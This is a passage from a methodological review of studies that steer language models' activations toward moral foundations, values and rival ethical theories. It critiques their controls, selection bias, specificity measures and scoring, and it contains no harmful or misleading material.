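where g records how sensitive the score is to each coordinate. A random vector would also produce a nearly straight line, and the line would slope upwards about half the time.

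Searching for the best layer makes an upward slope much more likely. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so suppose that a model's layers form five groups that respond independently. A random vector would then produce an upward slope in at least one group with probability 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97 per cent, and 68 out of 70 is also 97 per cent. The five groups are only an illustration, and some random vectors would fail the test of fit because steering by a fifth of an activation's length is not a very small change. The real slopes may also be far steeper than random ones, but the count of 68 doesn't measure steepness.

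The p-values also don't show that the result would hold for other items or wordings. The seven scores for each line are deterministic, so a low p-value shows only that they lie close to a line.

The selected slope also overestimates the vector's effect, because the same answers are used to choose the layer and to estimate the slope. Some layers will happen to suit the exact wording of six items. A researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on three items of each subscale and reporting the slope on the other three, or by fixing the layer in advance.

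### What random vectors would add

Yu and colleagues do not report steering with random vectors. They use random directions as a baseline when they compare their vectors with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many simpler components. That comparison does not involve the questionnaire.

A random vector can have a sizeable effect. In an experiment on narrative text, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that one random vector lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. At the lower strength, the intended vector moved the outcome by 23.7 points in one direction and 17.8 in the other, relative to the random vector. Without that comparison, a reader could not have told how much of the intended vector's effect was due to disturbing the model.

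The kind of random vector matters too. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses three kinds:

- Directions drawn from all directions equally, which match the real vector only in length.
- Random directions within the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most. These are a harder test because the model is more likely to respond to them.
- Vectors built from the real pairs of texts, with a coin toss for each pair to decide which text to subtract from which. These keep the texts and the method but scramble the labels.

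The third kind is the most demanding, but such a vector can still partly align with the real one by chance, so a researcher should report how similar the two are. The vignettes are not paired, so the equivalent control for a care vector would be to shuffle the "care" and "social norm" labels and recompute the difference in means. The search for the best layer should then be repeated for each shuffled vector. If the real care vector's slope is steeper than those of 99 out of 100 shuffled vectors, the search cannot explain the steeper slope.

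Reversing the answer scale is another useful control. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of the same length. In standardized units, the steering vectors had an average effect of 4.94 with the original coding and about 0 with the coding reversed. A vector that acted only on what the answers mean would have had the same effect under both codings.

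### A table of vectors against subscales

The other gap is that, in the main experiment, Yu and colleagues report only the subscale that matches each vector. They do use the difference between the care and authority scores to choose a layer for a separate vector that contrasts those two foundations, but this doesn't show how the care vector affected the loyalty or purity scores. Abootorabi and colleagues criticize steering research in general for looking at one value or behaviour at a time.

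The remedy is to record every vector's effect on every subscale. In this invented example, effects are measured in points on the five-point scale. The first five rows show vectors with specific effects, and the last row shows the pattern all five would produce if they shared one general effect, such as making the model more inclined to agree.

| Vector | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
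|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Loyalty | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Authority | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Purity | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Any of the five, if the effect is general | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A researcher who plotted only the matching subscales would get the same five numbers in both cases: 0.50, 0.40, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.40. A simple index tells the cases apart:

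S = 1 − (average size of the changes on other subscales) / (average change on the matching subscale).

When the effects are specific, the matching subscales rise by 0.40 on average and the others by 0.075, so S = 1 − 0.075/0.40 ≈ 0.81. When the effect is general, both groups rise by 0.40 on average, so S = 0.

The index ignores the sign of each change because rises and falls can otherwise cancel out. Authority and purity rose by about as much as care and fairness fell when Andersen and Dichas steered Gemma 4 towards loyalty. With signs included, these four changes average −0.3 points and the index is about 1.05, which would suggest a perfectly specific vector. Without signs, they average about 7.4 points, compared with a 5.7-point rise in loyalty, and the index is −0.3.

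The target for the index should be below 1, because related foundations should move together. In the Norwegian sample, the ten correlations between foundations average 0.40. If all five scores vary about equally, a vector that moved the foundations together as much as they vary together among people would have an index of about 0.6. A much higher value would mean that the vector separates the foundations more sharply than people do.

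Choosing the layer where the matching subscale rises most can make even random vectors look specific to their foundations. Suppose random vectors have unrelated effects on the five subscales, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher picks the best of ten independent layers. The matching subscale will rise by 1.54 on average, while the average absolute change on the other four stays at 0.80. The index is then 1 − 0.80/1.54 ≈ 0.48.

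The full table would also help explain why some foundations are harder to steer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the slope was 0.24 for care, 0.19 for fairness and purity, 0.08 for loyalty and 0.04 for authority. Yu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes obedience and helpfulness part of what the model treats as normal, so subtracting social norms removes much of the authority and loyalty vectors. Alternatively, the authority vector may work but the authority items may be hard to shift. If the care vector also barely moved the authority score while the authority vector moved other scores, the items would be the more likely cause.

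To support their explanation, Yu and colleagues report that steering along individual sparse-autoencoder features gave steeper slopes than steering along the whole vector in 17 of 20 cases, including for authority and loyalty. They infer that instruction tuning hides these concerns without erasing them. However, steering along the features also disrupted the model more. At the strongest negative setting, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MMLU score by 3.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the whole vector. Without scores on the other subscales, it is unclear whether the features recovered a hidden concern for authority or just had a stronger effect on everything.

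### Prompts and vectors on the Norwegian questionnaire

Andersen and Dichas tried to shift models toward individualizing or binding concerns in two ways. They first wrote descriptions of two people for models to imitate, one who cares above all about suffering and fair treatment, and one who cares above all about loyalty, institutions and tradition. They then built vectors meant to capture the same contrast.

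The effect of the descriptions was measured as the sum of two differences: how much higher the binding scores were under the binding description than under the individualizing one, and how much higher the individualizing scores were under the individualizing description than under the binding one. Out of a possible 60 points, the total was 32.6 for Gemma 4, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B. The descriptions nearly state the answers to the questionnaire, so these results show that the models can follow a stated outlook but are weaker evidence about any moral concern of their own.

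The vectors had a very different effect on Gemma 4.

| Condition | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Individualizing vector | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Binding vector | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 |

The individualizing vector lowered care and fairness and raised the three binding scores. The binding vector lowered all five scores. The contrast, calculated as it was for the descriptions, is 10.8 points on the individualizing scores and −8.7 on the binding scores, or 2.1 in total. The vectors therefore produced about 6 per cent as much of the intended effect as the descriptions did.

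The vectors stopped the questionnaire from working in the two Qwen models. Steering either model towards loyalty left its five foundation scores within 0.13 points of one another. Qwen3-14B's scores fell to about 8.8 with the individualizing vector and 7.0 with the binding vector. The lowest possible score is 6, so the model was answering nearly every item with the lowest number.

These failures don't show that Yu and colleagues' vectors would behave the same way. Andersen and Dichas relied on one pair of sentences per vector and used layer 15 in every model, which avoids selection bias but may be a poor layer for some of them. They chose the steering strength on NorMistral-7B, which had failed the questionnaire's attention check, and did not adjust it to the length of each model's activations. The Qwen results look like the effect of steering too strongly. Still, Andersen and Dichas found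 these problems because they reported all five scores.

Their other outcome measure, the squared distance from the average Norwegian respondent, is easier to misread. It gives less weight to differences in directions where people vary a lot. A description of an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent reduced this distance by 44 per cent in Gemma 4, 62 per cent in Qwen3-14B and 77 per cent in Qwen3-8B. The description included no survey results, but its mention of a "moderate" moral outlook may have been enough to pull extreme answers towards the middle. A description of a moderate person from an unnamed country would test this.

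Steering Gemma 4 towards betrayal also reduced its distance from the Norwegian average by 65 per cent, from 5.42 to 1.87, but this is not evidence that betrayal is a typical Norwegian value. The vector lowered the model's very high care and fairness scores by about 5 points each and raised the other three scores by 1.0 to 3.3 points. All five scores ended up moderately above the Norwegian averages. This pattern gets a fairly small distance because people's scores tend to rise and fall together.

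### What a stable knowledge score leaves out

Yu and colleagues tested 11 of their 14 models on 2,000 MMLU questions. Within the range of steering strengths used for the questionnaire, accuracy never fell by more than 2.25 percentage points. One of the 11 models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 26.5 per cent before steering, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so its score had almost no room to fall.

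For the other models, the results are good evidence that steering did not cause general damage. But they do not show whether the care vector changed loyalty, honesty or the readiness to refuse requests, because a model can answer chemistry questions equally well with quite different moral attitudes. Only about 9 per cent of MMLU's questions cover moral scenarios and moral disputes, so a fall of 10 points on those questions would lower the overall score by less than 1 point.

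MMLU scoring is also less sensitive than the questionnaire scoring. A model gets an MMLU question right if the correct option has the highest probability, so a fall in that probability from 0.60 to 0.45 doesn't change the score as long as the other options stay lower. The questionnaire score is an average weighted by probability, so moving the same 0.15 from "3" to "5" raises an item's rating by 0.30. A vector can therefore produce smooth changes on the questionnaire and none on MMLU even if it disturbs both kinds of answer equally.

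Sauter and Schirmer's context vectors all slightly lowered accuracy on MMLU, but nobody could have predicted their effects on ETHICS from the MMLU scores. The relational vector left ETHICS scores almost unchanged, while the other two lowered them at higher strengths. With every vector, accuracy on the commonsense part of ETHICS was highest when steering pushed the model strongly towards breaking rules.

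Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not comprehensively measure changes in refusals, bias or toxicity. Anyone who wants to use such a vector should measure these directly, along with the other moral subscales. Where possible, they should score them by probability to detect small shifts.

### Transfer to values and political views

The best argument for Yu and colleagues' interpretation comes from two instruments that are not based on Moral Foundations Theory. They built a vector running from the authority vignettes to the care vignettes and chose its layer using the MFQ-2. They then gave the steered models a 21-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values. Steering towards care should raise universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) and the average of the two, which Schwartz calls self-transcendence. It should lower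 tradition, conformity and the broader cluster of conservation values. Across 14 models and six outcomes, 64 of the 84 effects had the predicted sign.

Because some outcomes overlap, the 84 cells can't be treated as independent coin tosses, which would almost never give 64 out of 84. When universalism and benevolence both rise, their average has to rise too, so the cell for that average adds no information. Conservation also overlaps with tradition and conformity, because it includes both.

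Yu and colleagues subtracted each model's average rating from its scores to remove any general preference for high or low numbers. This is sensible, but it also connects the scores, because when some go up, others have to go down. If steering raised the ratings of the five items on universalism and benevolence by 0.42 each and changed nothing else, the average over 21 items would rise by 5 × 0.42/21 = 0.10. After the subtraction, universalism and benevolence would have risen by 0.32 and every other value would have fallen by 0.10. All six outcomes would then have the predicted sign, although the model's ratings of tradition and conformity had not changed.

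The results show this dependence. If the cells were independent and each had a 76 per cent chance of being right, all six signs would be right in about 0.76⁶ ≈ 20 per cent of models, or roughly 3 of the 14. They were all right in 8 models and all wrong in one. If the six signs always moved together, a vector with no real connection to values would get all six right in 7 of the 14 models on average. The actual dependence is between these two extremes. Related models, such as the four from the Llama family, also provide less evidence than unrelated ones would.

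Counting signs also gives tiny effects the same weight as large ones. In Qwen2.5-14B-Base, a slope of 0.001 for benevolence counts as a success, although it amounts to a change of only 0.0002 points at full strength. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by contrast, conformity fell by about 0.24 points.

The six outcomes omit security, which is also part of Schwartz's conservation cluster and should fall as well. If the cluster's score is the plain average of its three values, the published slopes imply that security fell in only 8 of the 14 models and rose in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even though that model had all six predicted signs.

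Steering towards care clearly failed to shift political ideology as expected. When the models placed themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative, only 4 of the 14 moved in the liberal direction. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is noisy and that instruction tuning discourages models from stating political views. Instruction tuning would explain the four instruction-tuned models whose answers did not move, but not the six models that became more conservative, because four of those were base models, which have had no such training.

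Yu and colleagues' interpretation still has some support. A general tendency to agree cannot explain the Schwartz results, because the centring removes it. The care vignettes describe cruelty to strangers, and the Schwartz questionnaire describes what people value in life. In the models where the transfer worked, the vector therefore affected more than responses to the MFQ-2's wording. The models that responded poorly in the main experiment were also mostly the ones in which transfer failed. These results are convergent evidence for a broad contrast between caring and obedient attitudes, at least in the Llama models and most of the Qwen2.5 base models.

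The transfer experiment used a single vector that contrasts care with authority, so it does not provide evidence about each foundation separately. To support the claim of "construct-level interventions" on care itself, researchers would have to test the original care vector on the Schwartz questionnaire and show that its effects differ from those of the fairness and purity vectors. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* compares vectors for rival moral theories in this way.

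## Comparing steering vectors built for rival moral theories

If a Kantian steering vector makes a model's answers more Kantian, it may have strengthened Kantian reasoning in particular, or it may have made the model argue more explicitly about ethics, which would raise its score for any moral theory. Comparing it with random vectors can't separate these explanations because random vectors have neither effect. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Weilun Xu and Zipeng Sun propose a better control, a vector built the same way for a rival theory. They call this comparison the competing-target test.

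The test was applied to Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism. Deceiving a friend can be wrong under both theories. The Kantian objects that deception treats the friend merely as a means, and the utilitarian objects that the lie reduces welfare overall. Because the two theories can reach the same verdict, the test scores only the reasons an answer gives.

### How the test works

A language model scores every answer for both theories. For each theory, it gives 0 to 2 points for the standard the answer uses, 0 to 2 for how the answer applies that standard to the case, and 0 to 2 for how well the standard supports the conclusion. Dividing the total by six gives a score Y between 0 and 1. Let t be the target theory, t̄ its rival, and Δ the change from the unsteered answer. For an instruction or vector q,

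Sel(q) = Δₜ(q) − Δₜ̄(q)

Spec(t) = Yₜ(vₜ) − Yₜ(vₜ̄).

Selectivity compares two scores under one vector, and specificity compares one score under two vectors. In a table of vectors against subscales, these would be comparisons within a row and within a column. Here is an invented example:

| | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kantian vector | 0.62 | 0.58 |
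| Utilitarian vector | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.12, but it also raises the utilitarian score by 0.08, so its selectivity is only 0.04. Its specificity is 0.62 − 0.60 = 0.02, because the utilitarian vector raises the Kantian score almost as much. The utilitarian vector has a selectivity of 0 and a specificity of 0.02. The two vectors' average specificity always equals their average selectivity, which here is 0.02.

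Xu and Sun report this average because one vector may be stronger than the other. Suppose neither vector has a specific effect, each unit of general strength raises both scores by 0.05, and the Kantian vector has two units and the utilitarian vector one. The specificities are then +0.05 and −0.05, which average to 0. Averaging does not cancel the difference in strength if general strength raises one theory's score more than the other's. If each unit raised the Kantian score by 0.08 and the utilitarian score by 0.02, the specificities would be +0.08 and −0.02, and the average would be 0.03 even though neither vector had a specific effect.

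A small study can easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant result would not show that two vectors are equivalent. Xu and Sun therefore chose a margin in advance of 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half a point on the six-point rubric. A configuration is one way of building vectors, at one strength, in one model. It counts as below the margin if the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent interval for its average specificity is below 1/12. An estimate of 0.03 would meet this standard with an upper bound of 0.05, but would be inconclusive with an upper bound of 0.10.

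Instructions are the positive control, a treatment that should work if the test works at all. If telling a model to reason as a Kantian did not separate the two scores, we could learn nothing from the vectors also failing to separate them.

### What prompting and steering did

The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. The situations came from MoReBench and MoralChoice, a dataset of scenarios with two possible actions. For 64 situations, Xu and Sun recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt in layer 20 of 32. They did this once with a neutral request for a decision and reasons, and once with a request to apply a theory that included the theory's definition.

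They turned the differences into vectors in three ways: the mean, the main direction of variation, and the weights of a classifier. They did this for each combination of two theories, two datasets, two samples and two positions of the instruction, which gives 48 vectors per model. They then tested the vectors on eight new situations, and tested the main configuration (the mean vectors at the higher of two strengths) on 24 more.

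| | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from naming the theory in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Separation from also defining it | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Highest upper bound for any vector configuration | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Average specificity of the main configuration, all 32 situations | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Vector pairs giving identical answers, lower strength | 20% | 19% | 59% |
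| Vector pairs giving identical answers, higher strength | 5% | 8% | 31% |

All 18 configurations in the main experiment fell below the margin. In one situation, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer was to follow the policy. It mentioned due process and possible harm to an innocent student, and scored 0.83 for both theories. With the Kantian instruction, the model wrote about universal laws, and the scores became 1.00 and 0.00. With either the Kantian or the utilitarian vector, both scores stayed at 0.83, and the two steered answers differed in only a few phrases.

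Most of the instruction's effect in this example came from removing utilitarian reasons. The Kantian score could rise by at most 0.17, while the utilitarian score fell by 0.83. A vector that only added Kantian reasons could not have separated the two scores nearly as much.

The results also show that a gain on the target score may not carry over to new situations. On four situations set aside for tuning, three configurations raised their target's score by 0.09 or 0.10 and passed a conventional check that included a comparison with random vectors. On the new situations, all three lowered that score by 0.02 to 0.07.

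### How strong the steering was

The main experiment steered weakly, and two vectors that have little effect will look equivalent regardless of what they contain. The highest steering strength was between a sixth and a half of the natural strength, which is the length of the average difference between instructed and neutral activations. In 14 of the 15 cases where Xu and Sun compared total effects across strengths, the two scores together changed by less than 1/12.

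The same caution applies to the identical answers in Qwen, because most of them also matched the unsteered answer. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all the identical answers differed from the unsteered one, so the two vectors had changed those answers in the same way.

Steering at natural strength is therefore a better test. The average specificity of the mean vectors was 0.03 in Llama and 0.02 in the other two models. Only Llama's result was clearly below the margin. The 95 per cent intervals reached 0.09 in OLMo and 0.10 in Qwen, so the test was inconclusive for those two models. Even these upper limits are about a tenth of the separation that an instruction produced. The evidence that the vectors do far less than an instruction is stronger than the evidence that they are interchangeable.

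### What the two vectors share

Any two vectors can be written as a shared part and a specific part:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d,

where s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K − v_U)/2. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c, the squared length of s is (1 + c)/2 and that of d is (1 − c)/2. With c = 0.875, d has a squared length of 0.0625, or 6.25 per cent of the total, and a length of 0.25. The measured similarities averaged 0.85 to 0.90, and Xu and Sun report that the specific part carried 5 to 8 per cent.

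In this example, adding one unit of v_K moves the activation by about 0.97 along s and 0.25 along d. Doubling the strength doubles both, so stronger steering does not increase the Kantian part of the shift relative to the rest.

To find out what s represents, Xu and Sun built directions from other instructions. They found that s was more similar to the direction for applying an unnamed ethical framework than to the direction for adding a non-moral paragraph of the same length as the theories' definitions. The directions for virtue ethics and two theories based on agreements between people also shared the component. Steering with the non-moral paragraph's direction changed neither score, so the extra text alone does not explain the effect of s.

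They conclude that s mainly represents a request to apply some framework. The request may not be specific to ethics, because s had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the component shared by instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective, but only 0.2 to 0.4 with the one shared by instructions to take an optimistic or a pessimistic tone. This counts against the idea that s represents ethical justification in general. But about half of the squared length of s (1 − 0.7² = 0.51) lies outside the direction of the economic and legal component, so part of s could still concern ethics.

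The shared part also favoured Kantian reasoning. When added alone, it moved answers in that direction with a seventh to a third of prompting's selectivity. A random vector of similar length had about a tenth of prompting's effect in the same direction, because disturbing the models lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. The shared part was clearly stronger than the random vector only in OLMo. If only the Kantian vector had been tested, this general drift would have been mistaken for an effect of that vector.

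*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for five traits in two models, very different vectors can also have the same effect. Passing the competing-target test would therefore show only that a vector affects its target more than the rival vector does.

### Cases in which vectors separated the targets

Vectors for tone passed the same test, so an ordinary steering vector can pass it. The optimistic and pessimistic vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.5, so the specific part made up 25 to 40 per cent of their squared length. At twice the natural strength, their average specificity was 0.22 to 0.28, or a quarter to four tenths of the effect of prompting for the tone. At that strength, the vectors for moral theories reached at most about a sixth of the effect of prompting.

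Steering along d alone removes the shared part. At natural strength, this recovered about a tenth of prompting's selectivity, no more than a random direction did. Greater strengths recovered a quarter to four tenths without much loss of coherence or accuracy, compared with at most an eighth for a random direction. The models have a usable direction between the two theories, but comparing each theory with a neutral instruction mostly hides it. Comparing the theories with each other is therefore a better way to find a direction for steering between them.

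A few other pairs of vectors reached the margin. In Llama, the mean vectors reached it at layer 26, with a specificity of 0.09, entirely because of the Kantian vector. This result may be due to chance, since the mean vectors did not reach the margin at layers 24 and 28, and it was one success among 24 configurations in the layer test.

Three pairs of vectors in OLMo reached 0.12 to 0.16 under stronger steering: vectors from instructions that only named the theory, mean vectors at twice their strength, and vectors applied at three layers at once. But both vectors in each pair lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian one lowered it more. In that case, averaging does not remove differences in general strength. Two of the pairs also made the answers worse in quality.

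Prompting probably works better because the model can keep attending to the instruction as it writes. Xu and Sun replaced the activations at the last prompt token, in every layer, with those produced by the theory instruction. This gave the model the same next-word probabilities as the instructed model, but the answer that followed showed almost none of the separation, because the replaced activations could not supply what the instruction's tokens contribute later in the answer.

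### How far to trust the scores

Qwen3.5-27B scored the answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 rescored 720 from each model. The two scorers' utilitarian scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.68, but their Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34. Claude's Kantian scores were also 0.26 to 0.39 lower on average. The rubric is not supposed to reward general rule-following, yet Qwen gave the teacher's answer about policy and due process 0.83 for Kantian reasoning. Scorers may disagree about how strictly to apply that exclusion.

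The two scorers agreed on how to classify every configuration they both assessed, and both sets of scores showed large effects of prompting. But a poor scorer makes two vectors more likely to look equivalent. If a scorer registers only half of any real difference, a true specificity of 0.12 will appear as 0.06, which is below the margin. Philosophers could check whether the scorers miss real differences by rating pairs of answers without knowing which vector produced each one.

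### Control over which theory an answer names

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) report much greater control over moral theories. They steered three older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Yi-1.5-6B-Chat, between deontology and utilitarianism. They trained probes on the corresponding parts of ETHICS to find attention heads that carried information relevant to both theories. They then searched each layer's feed-forward network for units aligned with the model's output direction for the word "deontology" or "utilitarianism". Blocking the signal from the shared heads to one theory's units should favour the other theory.

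For finer control, they ran the models with each theory blocked in turn and extracted a direction for each from the activations. Let a be the deontological direction minus the utilitarian one, and let w_D and w_U be the weights that a user requests for the two theories. The method makes the smallest change Δh to the activation h that satisfies

a·(h + Δh) = log(w_D/w_U).

For a utilitarian weight of 0.8, the right-hand side is log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. If a·h = 0.61 and the squared length of a is 2, the required change is −a, because (−1.39 − 0.61)/2 = −1.

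The prompt told the models to judge a Reddit story and give a one-sentence reason beginning "From a [theory] perspective". The main outcome was how likely the model was to name utilitarianism rather than deontology there.

| Average probability of naming utilitarianism | Llama-2 | Vicuna | Yi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62% | 81% | 58% |
| Deontology blocked | 84% | 61% | 89% |
| Utilitarianism blocked | 20% | 15% | 16% |

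Blocking worked in both directions in Llama-2 and Yi, but blocking deontology made Vicuna less likely to name utilitarianism. The finer method kept Llama-2 within 5 percentage points of the requested weight at all 11 settings.

This outcome is a weak measure of moral reasoning. Yuan and colleagues chose the units by their connection to the theories' names and then measured whether the names changed. The model also writes the name before the reason, so once it has written "utilitarian", that word prompts it to give a utilitarian reason. Steering might change only the name and leave the model to supply a matching reason. People judged that the reason matched the name in 81 of 100 answers from Llama-2 and 85 of 100 from Vicuna, but we would expect that whether steering changed the reasoning or only the name. Fixing the name in advance and then steering towards the other theory would show whether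 the vector changes the reasons.

In a further test that provides better evidence, the researchers asked Llama-2 to choose between never violating rights or duties (A) and maximizing overall welfare (B), without naming either theory. The model chose B in 60 per cent of runs when the requested utilitarian weight was 60 per cent, and in 23 per cent when it was 30 per cent. The steering therefore affects more than the model's response to the theories' names. But all 495 runs at each setting used the same question with the options in the same order, so steering that only made the model favour the letter B would give the same result.

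Yuan and colleagues' prompting baseline agrees with the competing-target results. When the prompt gave all the weight to one theory, Llama-2's average probability of naming utilitarianism was almost exactly 100 or 0 per cent, depending on the theory, which was slightly closer to the target than with steering. This does not fit their statement that prompting offered little separation in Llama-2. Prompting failed at intermediate weights, giving 76 per cent when the target was 60, and 10 per cent when it was 40. Steering is better for producing a particular mixture, but only as an average over many answers. An average of 60 per cent does not mean that utilitarian reasons get 60 per cent of the weight in each answer.

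### A direction between rules and consequences

Shi studied a direction between questions framed by rules and questions framed by consequences, and explicitly did not interpret it as one between moral theories. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering along it changed the log-odds of "acceptable" against "unacceptable" by 1.7 on average, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for two random vectors. Rewriting the question from one framing to the other had about as large an effect as steering. The steering result is evidence that the direction affects verdicts, but Shi did not score the reasons in steered answers. With neutral prompts, a text's position along the direction was unrelated to the style of reasoning the model chose (r = −0.06).

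The evidence that steering corrected only rule-framed errors is weak because it comes from just ten pairs of questions. Each pair presents one scenario with a rule framing and a consequence framing, which have opposite correct answers. In one scenario, a doctor must give a single dose either to a 70-year-old who was first in the queue or to a child. Steering corrected three of the ten rule-framed answers and changed none of the ten consequence-framed ones. If three of the twenty answers changed at random, all three would have the same framing about 21 per cent of the time.

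A general shift towards answering "acceptable" could also explain the result. In the doctor example, "acceptable" is the correct answer to the rule-framed question but not to the consequence-framed one. If most pairs follow this pattern, the shift would correct rule-framed errors. The model may have been too confident in its consequence-framed answers, eight of which were already right, for steering to change them. Shi acknowledges both this ceiling and a general bias towards acceptance. The reported effects also conflict. For rule-framed questions about permitted acts, the same direction, layer and strength raised the log-odds of "acceptable" by 2.0 in one analysis and lowered them by 1.1 in another.

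### Whether the findings conflict

| Study | What the researchers scored | Competing control | Random vectors | Comparison with prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Sun | Reasons from each theory, separately | Vector for the rival theory | Yes | Yes |
| Yuan and colleagues | Which theory the answer names | Steering towards the other theory | No | Yes |
| Shi | Acceptable or unacceptable | Steering the opposite way | Two | Rewritten questions |

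Shi and Yuan et al. both used directions that run from one framework or framing to the other, so reversing the direction gives a competing vector. Neither study scores the two theories separately. Yuan et al. used a measure in which the probabilities for the two theories add up to 100 per cent, so it cannot detect a vector that strengthens both. They also discarded answers that discussed both theories.

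The findings are mostly compatible. A vector that contrasts Kantian with neutral instructions can fail to separate the reasons a model gives in free-form answers, even if a direction between two theories changes which theory the model names or what verdict it reaches. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* likewise found that directions for different moral systems could partly substitute for one another.

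The outcome measure probably explains much of the remaining difference. One of Yuan and colleagues' baselines took directions from prompts that named each theory and applied them at a single layer. With this baseline, Llama-2's average probability of naming utilitarianism ranged from 15 to 84 per cent. Xu and Sun also used a broadly similar contrast at one layer, but they scored the reasons in free answers, and steering recovered only about a tenth of prompting's effect. The models, steering strengths and calibration also differed, so a direct test would apply Yuan and colleagues' full method to free answers and score each answer for both theories.

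### Prompting and training as alternatives

An instruction can change the reasons in a model's answer without making the model apply a theory consistently. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) asked three models about closely related versions of the same situation under the same ethical stance, then translated the answers into logical statements and compared them in pairs. Up to 78 per cent of the comparisons contained a contradiction, depending on the stance and scenario. Some of these contradictions may come from the method, because the versions differed slightly in the moral tension they presented and language models did part of the translation. Still, when prompts separate moral theories well, that is evidence about the reasons in single answers, not about a stable commitment to a theory.

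Better steering methods may also narrow the gap with prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering to imitate a prompt's effect on a model's activations, with a different strength for each activation. In one set of experiments on traits, its best version, which acts on all layers, outperformed prompting in all three models tested. Xu and Sun did not test trained interventions, so such methods might still separate moral theories.

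Another option is to train the model itself. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for decisions and reasoning that fit one moral theory. On new scenarios, the model's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. But this score is hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled which of two actions each theory favours, and it often picked the same action for different theories. *MoralReason* then converted Qwen's agreement with utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics into shares that add up to 1, using a formula that can magnify small differences.

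A model could score well on this measure by always choosing the same option. In the evaluation set, action 2 was the utilitarian choice in 41 per cent of scenarios, the virtuous choice in 28 per cent and the deontological choice in 25 per cent. A model that always chose action 2 would fail to match the utilitarian label in most scenarios, yet its utilitarian share would be about 0.90 if the formula's temperature, which controls how much it magnifies differences, were 0.05. A clearer measure would be how often the trained model chooses the utilitarian action in scenarios where the theories recommend different actions.
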